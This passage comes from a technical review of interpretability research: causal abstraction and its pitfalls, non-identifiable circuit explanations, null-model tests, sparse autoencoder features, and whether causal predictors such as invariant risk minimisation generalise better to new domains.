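The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. A swap combines parts of two states, and the result is often a state that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate such a state into any activations. For the adding network, these can be activations that lead to an output of 12, if the hypothesis is that S = a + b is computed first, or to whatever output a different algorithm predicts. When the combined state does match an ordinary input, the output is already right because the network performs the task.

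The proof shows only that such a map exists, and finding one could be impractical. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained neural networks as flexible maps and compared them with rotations. One test used a small network that received two pairs of vectors and had to detect when the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that checks each pair separately dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The flexible maps even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

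The researchers also tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million weights on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses it to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million weights or more had learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the maps must have supplied the algorithm. The theorem covers only models that can do the task, so the result is in that respect stronger than the theorem predicts.

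The result depended on the map when the test was run on training checkpoints of the largest Pythia model. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. Rotations came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. These scores seem to favour rotations, though Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may supply part of the solution.

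Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other ways. If they allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Higher scores on a benchmark

The dilemma complicates comparisons between methods. Besides its tests of circuits, the MIB benchmark tests how well methods locate a given variable in a model's activations. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many features without using the hypothesised algorithm. They then used a supervised search to pick the features that best matched the variable, and ran the same search on plain neurons. As a baseline, they swapped the entire activation vector.

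Arad and colleagues report two further methods from one team in the 2025 competition. Both add non-linear functions to DAS. One adds a small neural network, and the other adds only a function that limits each value to between −1 and 1. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, for three variables: the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the country a city is in, and the carry in an addition problem.

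| Method | Answer position | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire activation vector | 46% | 47% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| Neurons | 66% | 53% | 47% |
| DAS | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| DAS with simple function | not run | 70% | 53% |
| DAS with small network | 81% | 70% | not run |

DAS did better than sparse autoencoders on all three variables, and the autoencoders did worse than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS did well, because it is the only one of their methods that uses the algorithm to construct directions rather than just choose among existing ones. This helps DAS find a variable that the network represents, but also makes it more likely to fit one that the network doesn't represent.

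The same problem applies to the non-linear methods. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may find features the model does not have, and call for more controls. Two details make the gains somewhat less suspicious. The simple function did as well as the small network on the country task, so the extra flexibility does not explain the gain there. The team also used the small network only while training the search, so the theorem about unrestricted maps may not apply to the final scores.

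The benchmark's private test set for the sentences about Mary and John contains names that do not appear in the training set. This demanding test would have been useful here, but the team did not enter its methods for that task.

### Held-out tests and limits on the map

Whether testing a map on new examples reveals overfitting depends on how much those examples differ from the training set. Sutter, Minder and colleagues obtained their 100% scores on random models using sentences outside the training set. When they also ensured that no name appeared in both sets, their flexible maps had low accuracy. A map can apparently learn how to handle particular names and apply this to new sentences without capturing a general rule about names.

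Geiger, Harding and Icard answer the theorem by appealing to generalisation. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm for its task, but they keep the permissive definition because a map that passes the test lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. They add that a true claim about implementation may still explain little, and that to be useful it should help predict what the network will do on untried inputs. For example, if a model compares prices by a general algorithm, it should also handle prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, and the same directions should hold the result of each comparison. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

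The theorem guarantees that these maps exist, but they can be hard to find in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues could not train one for an algorithm that first copies an entire input vector, and the score stayed near 50%. This difficulty gives little protection against crediting a network with an algorithm it doesn't implement, because the same kind of map reached 100% on language models with random weights. Requiring an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs gives more protection, although it doesn't settle how different those inputs have to be.

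The other remedy is to restrict the map, though in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that even linear maps can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose that one activation, g, is −1 after "the man" and +1 after "the woman". Another, n, is −1 after both because both subjects are singular. The model writes a plural verb only when n is positive. A linear map can describe the same state with u = g and w = n − g. If "the man" is the base and u is swapped in from "the woman", w stays at 0 and u becomes +1. Then n = w + u = 1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". It looks as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although it doesn't when the model runs normally.

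Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever there are two such directions and the inputs form sufficiently tight, separate groups along the first. They then found the gender effect in a Pythia model with a billion weights. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions, and it worked on held-out sentences. Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal the error, because the false connection works for new sentences too.

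They also applied this map to the carry in Llama-3.1, for which rotations had given poor results on the benchmark. It changed the tens digit much more reliably, and someone might have concluded that it had found the missing carry variable. But three further checks suggest otherwise:

- *Removing the subspace.* Llama-3.1 normally gets 99.1% of the sums right. After the researchers removed the two dimensions, it still got 98.8% right, compared with an average of 99.12% after they removed two random dimensions.
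- *Mapping its effects.* They moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a variable that the model really uses, the number of the subject in ordinary verb agreement, the two directions could line up.
- *Trying an absurd algorithm.* The same distinction between sums could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of carrying would require.

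One could restrict linear maps further. The proof for linear maps turns a difference between inputs towards the direction that changes the output and, if necessary, amplifies it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares the internal representations of different networks using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, which would prevent the amplification. But rotations do not lengthen vectors either, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

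Repeating the test on a randomly initialised copy of the network would expose maps that supply the algorithm themselves, but it might miss false connections between directions that arise only in training. Removing the subspace tests whether the model needs it, but a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the subspace was unused, because other parts of the network can compensate. The results for Llama-3.1 do not rule out a carry variable. The model may store one in a non-linear form, and finding it would take the kind of flexible map that can also find variables in a random network.

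## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

If a test of causal abstraction limits the maps it allows, a perfect score is harder to reach by accident, but several explanations may still reach it. Counting them is usually impossible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every candidate.

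### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and it makes no mistakes. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the ways researchers usually explain a network. One is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, and the other is to start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out.

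For the first approach, the researchers ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron computes a + b. Its value is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. The neuron is an OR gate if every value above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. Both readings fit all the activations, and each leads to different readings of the next layer. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

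In the second approach, the researchers chose just two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The usual tests therefore did not show which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is.

These counts include some explanations that hardly differ. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found that four fitted. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both" and another is "not (both or neither)". These two fit the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so few people would call them competing explanations. But other explanations on the list for that network differ in substance, because either of two neurons can serve as the one that detects "at least one". Someone who wanted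 to disable this step would need to know whether the network relies on one neuron or both.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The true number of circuit readings is higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

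Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the researchers added logic gates to the training, up to four gates, but did not fall significantly after that. They had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks but are also vastly larger, so these two trends do not predict how many explanations one of their behaviours would have.

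Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers had only three neurons each, yet they contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can complete a valid circuit from the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. The part they searched was still tiny, and none of the networks was a transformer. They accept that the problem may not affect large language models, but they think someone would have to show why it disappears.

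### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to predict what the photographs showed. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false alarms.

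*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about neural networks. Researchers have obtained plausible saliency maps, circuits and causal abstractions from networks with random weights, and classifiers can read concepts from the activations of such networks. The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error.* The result changes with the random seed or the sample, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction, as with the salmon.
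- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- *A mismatch between estimand and claim.* For example, a researcher shows that a classifier can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

A comparison with a null model can catch many of the mismatches. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and gives each result a score, such as the accuracy of the classifier. The p-value is

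p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with its B random copies. With 20 copies, it would come first by luck once in 21 times. A trained network that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy does as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. The error rate is valid for any number of copies, but the test can detect smaller differences with more copies.

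*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to BERT, using classifiers that predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of each layer. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" may be enough to guess the sentiment. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech instead, only those trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies.

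In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input words, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. By the final layers, the trained model clearly outperformed the random copies. Because the embeddings stayed the same, this comparison measures what the later layers add, whereas a comparison with a fully random copy would also have included the effect of training the embeddings.

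A low p-value is evidence that a score depends on what the network has learned. It does not help researchers choose between explanations that score equally well on the trained network. All 159 alignments in the XOR network score perfectly, so each would pass if the random copies scored lower.

### Too few observations or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons* traces non-identifiability to two sources. One is underspecification, where the data are compatible with many explanations. It mainly affects methods that record a network's behaviour without intervening, and the usual remedy is to restrict the explanations allowed, for example to simple classifiers. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods, and the remedy is to intervene in more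 ways.

The paper gives a small example of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal variables A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so do the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both variables but doesn't decide between the other two, since A and B play identical roles.

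In a further experiment, the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, and the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0 because it does not include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both variables predicts both results correctly, so a researcher who preferred smaller circuits would have rejected the correct one.

As long as one candidate explanation fits the network exactly, more experiments can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. The experiments to run were obvious in this example, but in a large network some pathways may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

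### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of units

Researchers have to decide what a network's circuits consist of before they can list them. The XOR study used single neurons. Anthropic (2023) called neurons an unnatural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

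Sparse autoencoders offer different units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the activations of a larger one as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f lists the strength of each feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity small:

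‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight.

Different sets of features can give the same low reconstruction error. Joshi and colleagues point out that mixing the features in any reversible way and undoing the mixing before the output leaves x̂ unchanged. The penalty rules out most such mixtures, but it may favour features that combine more basic ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Both reconstruct the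 activations perfectly, but the penalty favours the nine features.

Leask and colleagues then compared autoencoders of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. One had 768 features and another had 1,536. In the larger of these two, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", were not close in direction to any feature in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. The reconstruction error kept falling up to the largest autoencoder, which had 98,304 features, with no sign that the list of features was complete at any size.

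The larger autoencoders also had compound features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of one with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not fully account for many features. Leask and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

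### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers often judge features by how well a language model can describe them. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to pick out the words that activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to autoencoders for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compares the trained models with randomised versions.

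Features from trained and random networks had similar scores in the largest models, but the gap was wider in the small ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and its features scored close to chance. The test can therefore identify features without any pattern, but it often cannot show whether training produced the pattern.

The features themselves did differ. Those in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words in every layer, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they are more abstract. A description such as "active on the word 'river'" can be accurate even for a random network, because the network still transmits information about its input. A high score is therefore not evidence of something the network has learned to compute.

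### Single neurons as units

Even if many neurons respond to unrelated things, they have some advantages over the features of a sparse autoencoder. The network's architecture fixes the list of neurons, so researchers do not have to choose an autoencoder's size or consider how its penalty affects the features. Neurons also did better than sparse autoencoder features in the MIB benchmark's tests of locating known variables. But agreeing on the units would not leave researchers with a single explanation. The thousands of readings of the XOR network all used single neurons, but differed in which neurons mattered and what each one's values meant.

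### What causal representation learning can recover

Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with the choice of units mathematically. Its researchers assume that hidden variables c, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produce the observed data x through an unknown function, x = g(c). They then try to prove under which conditions a method will recover c from x. They usually count c as recovered even if the variables come out in a different order or on a different scale.

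Without further assumptions, recovery is impossible. Suppose sentiment c₁ and topic c₂ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Then the mixtures

u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

are also independent and follow the same distribution. Any data that c₁ and c₂ could have produced, u and v could have produced too, so collecting more of it does not help.

Data in which the variables change separately can help single out one explanation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If two texts differ only by 1 in sentiment, c₁ changes and c₂ does not, whereas u and v both change by about 0.71. A method that favours descriptions in which few variables change will therefore select c₁ and c₂. The theorem guarantees that the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order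 and scale, if the pairs differ in enough different combinations of concepts. If sentiment and topic always rose together by the same amount, only u would change, and the method would recover that mixture of the two.

Not every use requires recovering the variables fully. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher who only wants to classify activations can tolerate any invertible linear mixture of the variables. Steering requires separating the group of variables that belongs to a concept from the rest, and editing a particular fact requires separating each variable from all the others.

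These theorems identify a checkable assumption that would explain a method's success, such as that sentiment sometimes varies without topic in the training pairs. They do not show that real data meet the assumption. They also cover only what a method can recover from activations. A model may not use a variable that its activations contain, so finding out whether it does still requires an intervention.

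### Two audits of causal claims

It is uncertain how often researchers state such assumptions, but two audits have tried to measure related habits. One of them, a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, found that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the method supported (one of the original 186 was left out). When language models relabelled the claims, their estimates of this share ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced the original labels with human oversight, but its estimate was 41.9% when the researchers reran it with a fixed prompt.

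In the study, strong wording was as common in the rest of the papers as in the abstracts, at about 53% in both, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain it. It was most common in papers on finding circuits, averaging 64% of claims, and least common in applied papers, at 35%. A typical case is a patching experiment that shows an effect on the output and leads to a claim about "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

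In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They object to papers that treat a good test score as establishing a causal claim. A large patching effect, for example, supports a claim about a pathway only if the patch did not activate another, normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a test score as sufficient causal support, and three did so to some extent. The other two were critiques of such scores. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them.

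In a second audit, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, as expected, because abstracts do not have such sections. The number of papers that substituted a score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

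Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. Low agreement could equally mean that abstracts are the wrong place to look or that the coding rules were vague. The evidence that the problem is widespread is therefore weak, but their proposal depends little on it. They ask anyone who makes a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, one assumption would be that patching does not activate parallel pathways.

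### Does it matter whether an explanation is unique?

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. On this view, a long list of candidate algorithms shows only that the tests are limited. *The Dead Salmons* replies that realists have even more reason to care about identifiability, because evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which one the network implements. The network with variables A and B also shows that the true account may contain two complete pathways, each of which looks like a full explanation on its own.

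Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data. This can shorten the list, but in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues it still left more than one explanation. They also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected for having one more component. Choosing the simplest explanation is misleading in two of the cases above, where it discards the right circuit for A and B and prefers nine combinations to three colours and three shapes. A researcher who relies on simplicity is assuming something about how networks work and should state that assumption.

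Pragmatists do not think an explanation has to be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control a model. Defenders of distributed alignment search took this position in the dispute over dormant pathways. This view has some support from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

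Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task indicates success at a larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a method can look useful by chance, so pragmatists too need null models and uncertainty estimates.

The pragmatists are right only when the remaining explanations lead to the same conclusions for the intended use. All 85 circuits in the XOR network give the same answers, so any of them will do for predicting its output. In the network with A and B, an engineer who has found only the circuit with A may try to stop the behaviour by disabling A, but the behaviour will continue because B is enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, or at least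 describe the set. With such a report, the engineer would know that B might also be sufficient and could test disabling both.

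## Do models built on causes hold up better on new data?

A model can pass every test its developers run and then fail in a new place. One common reason is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) mentions chest X-ray classifiers that relied on features of the scanner. Zech and colleagues documented this problem in 2018 with a network for detecting pneumonia, trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so identifying the hospital system helped predict pneumonia. They scored the network by the chance that it rated a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new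 X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 at a third. Sorting the X-rays from the first two systems by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861.

Some researchers in causal inference propose to avoid shortcuts by predicting an outcome only from its causes. They assume that the mechanism producing the outcome stays fixed while other things shift. If C is the set of all direct causes of the outcome Y, then

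Pₑ(Y | C) is the same for every environment e

where an environment, or domain, is a source of data such as a hospital, a country or a year. Smoking may be more common in one country than in another, but on this assumption it affects the lungs in the same way in both.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, explain that, among all predictors, the one based on the causes has the smallest worst-case error over all possible interventions on the features, however large. This guarantee requires that the data include every direct cause and that the new environment does not change how those causes produce the outcome. Even then, another predictor may have a smaller error in a particular environment. If the shift is mild, a predictor that also uses symptoms of the outcome may do much better.

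A model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays cannot rely only on causes of the disease. Pneumonia causes the shadows on the image, so the model would have to ignore the image. A radiologist needs features whose relation to the disease is the same in every hospital, and effects of the disease can have this property too.

### Searching for stable relationships

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, looks for the causes of an outcome by comparing environments. It has three steps:

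1. Collect data on the same features and the same outcome from several environments.
2. For every possible set of features, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all the environments.
3. Keep only the features that belong to every set that passed.

If the outcome's mechanism is the same in every environment, the complete set of direct causes should pass the test. Step 3 then removes any feature that is not a cause, because that set doesn't include it. The method is conservative, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice it often returns few causes or none. This happens when the environments are too similar, or when something unmeasured affects both the features and the outcome.

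The method also needs features that could be causes, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause of anything. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore learns its own features. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give its objective as

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e separately

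Here Φ turns the input into a representation, w turns the representation into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Ordinary training only minimises the total error. IRM also requires the same w to be the best choice in every training environment, which rules out representations whose relationship to the outcome changes between environments.

This problem is too hard to solve directly, so researchers minimise an approximation:

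Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

In this version Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that scales it. A slope of zero means that making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalises any other slope.

The standard illustration uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The model has to tell low digits from high ones, but some labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test. When colour and shape disagree in the training data, colour is more likely to match the label. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that follows colour and is right 85% of the time in training but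 10% at test.

A model that uses only colour should be 90% confident in the first training environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. A model that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both. Whether IRM selects shape depends on λ. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, following colour with 85% confidence gives a total error of 0.85 over the two environments and a penalty of 0.015λ. Following shape gives an error of 1.12 and no penalty. The sum of error and penalty is lower for shape only if λ is greater than about 19.

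Grunenwald and colleagues ran similar tests with text. In one, they inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none at test. On Amazon book reviews, ordinary training got 11.7% of the test cases right and IRM got 67.2%. Across three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut, IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine tests where the shortcut was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

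IRM also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The researchers varied the correlation across training environments and reversed it at test, and IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. When the shortcut was the name of a well-known actor inserted into film reviews, a strong penalty greatly reduced the influence of the names but lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%.

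All these tests suit IRM, because the researchers made the shortcut vary between the training environments. In every test except the one with actors' names, they also completely reversed the shortcut in the test data. They trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, and they warn that a more flexible network may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

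Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that IRM can miss the best invariant predictor if it has too few training environments. Suppose each picture in the digit example also has a thick or thin border. In the first environment, colour matches the label 90% of the time and the border 80%, and in the second these figures are swapped. A model could count how many of the two cues point to "high". When the cues agree, they are right 97% of the time in both environments, and when they disagree, the count leaves both labels equally likely. Predicting from the count is right 85% of the time and incurs no penalty, so IRM does not favour shape. If each cue matches the label only 10% of the time at test, these predictions are right 10% of the time. A third training environment in which both cues match 90% of the time would expose the problem, but more shortcuts would require more environments.

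In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and many other methods for new domains on a collection of image datasets called DomainBed. They gave every method the same tuning and selection procedure, and none systematically outperformed ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) includes a table that illustrates typical differences on the task of recognising objects in a style absent from training, such as clip art or product photographs. Ordinary training averaged 60.6% and IRM 58.0%. CORAL, which matches the statistics of the representation across domains without looking for causes, averaged 62.4%.

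Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the failures of such methods to the assumptions behind them. The theories typically require many or very diverse training domains, and with only a few, nobody can check whether a learned representation is invariant. Forcing the representation to look the same in the available domains can also remove information needed in a new one. Vuong and colleagues note that methods that average several models have beaten ordinary training by a large margin, and their explanation is that averaging preserves more of the useful information.

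These comparisons test particular algorithms. Nastl and Hardt tested the causal hypothesis more directly by choosing the causal features themselves, for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each dataset's features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. The diabetes task, for example, has 25 features, and its domains are groups of people of different races. Four features, including education and past smoking, almost certainly affect diabetes. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, may affect it but may also change in response to it. Six, such as high blood pressure, are more likely to be its effects.

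In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains, up to the margin of error. They also tended to lose less accuracy in a new domain. In seven tasks, they lost significantly less than models restricted to clear causes. They lost more only when predicting hospital mortality, where the restricted model lost little because it always predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four related methods could run on eight tasks, and none improved on ordinary training with the wider set of possible causes. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks.

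The models restricted to clear causes often had very few features. For hospital mortality, they used 5 of 7,491, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common outcome. As Nastl and Hardt note, these results do not refute the guarantee, which requires every direct cause. The results do show what an analyst can expect when choosing causes from the features in such datasets.

### Were the tests fair?

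Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the hypothesis's main assumption failed in these datasets. In the three tasks where causal models had done worst relative to other models, they looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. It changed most for several supposed causes, including place of birth and race in the income task. It hardly changed for many other features, so a model could safely use them. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features, or unmeasured variables affected both the supposed causes and the outcome.

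Misclassification alone probably does not explain the result. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random sets of features for each task, and none clearly did better than using all the features, except in one task about whether students answer questions correctly. In that task, accuracy in new domains rose when they removed the feature for the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

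Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. When s is also 1 at test, the model that uses everything does better. When s is −1, the relation between r and the outcome reverses, and the model that uses only x does better. However, if the equation describes how y arises, r is a cause of y as well. The simulation therefore shows that models should avoid unstable features, which is true whether or not those features are causes.

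Machlanski and colleagues agree with Nastl and Hardt that the size of the shift matters. A predictor that uses a shortcut may start with a large advantage that a small shift will not remove. Nastl and Hardt found in their simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They think anyone who recommends causal methods should now supply real datasets on which the methods succeed. Their two suggested candidates are predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the record system.

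The choice of dataset and score can change which method looks best. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods on benchmarks designed to contain shortcuts, using accuracy on the worst group of cases, such as water birds photographed on land. The best method on a benchmark called Waterbirds was the second worst on another, NICO++. On a third, ordinary training did about equally well on every group, so there was no shortcut problem to solve. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. Averages can also hide a benefit. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) presents a method based on causal structure that was only competitive on average across domains but had the best accuracy in the worst domain. That result would matter more than the average to a hospital that might be the worst domain.

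### A few labelled cases from the new population

A hospital can often label a few of its own cases before it relies on a model, and use them to choose between a cautious predictor and one that uses every feature. Kostin and colleagues work out how many labelled cases the hospital needs when the predictors are linear.

The example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The outcome is a number equal to the sum of the causes plus random variation, and each symptom equals the outcome plus its own random variation. This gives three estimates of the outcome, one from the causes together and one from each symptom, each with an average squared error of 1. Averaging all three reduces the error to 1/3. In a population with different skin tones, one symptom shifts by an amount t, which moves the average by t/3 and adds t²/9 to its error. The causes shift too, but the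 outcome moves with them, so their shift adds no error to predictors that use both causes.

| Features used | Error with no shift | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
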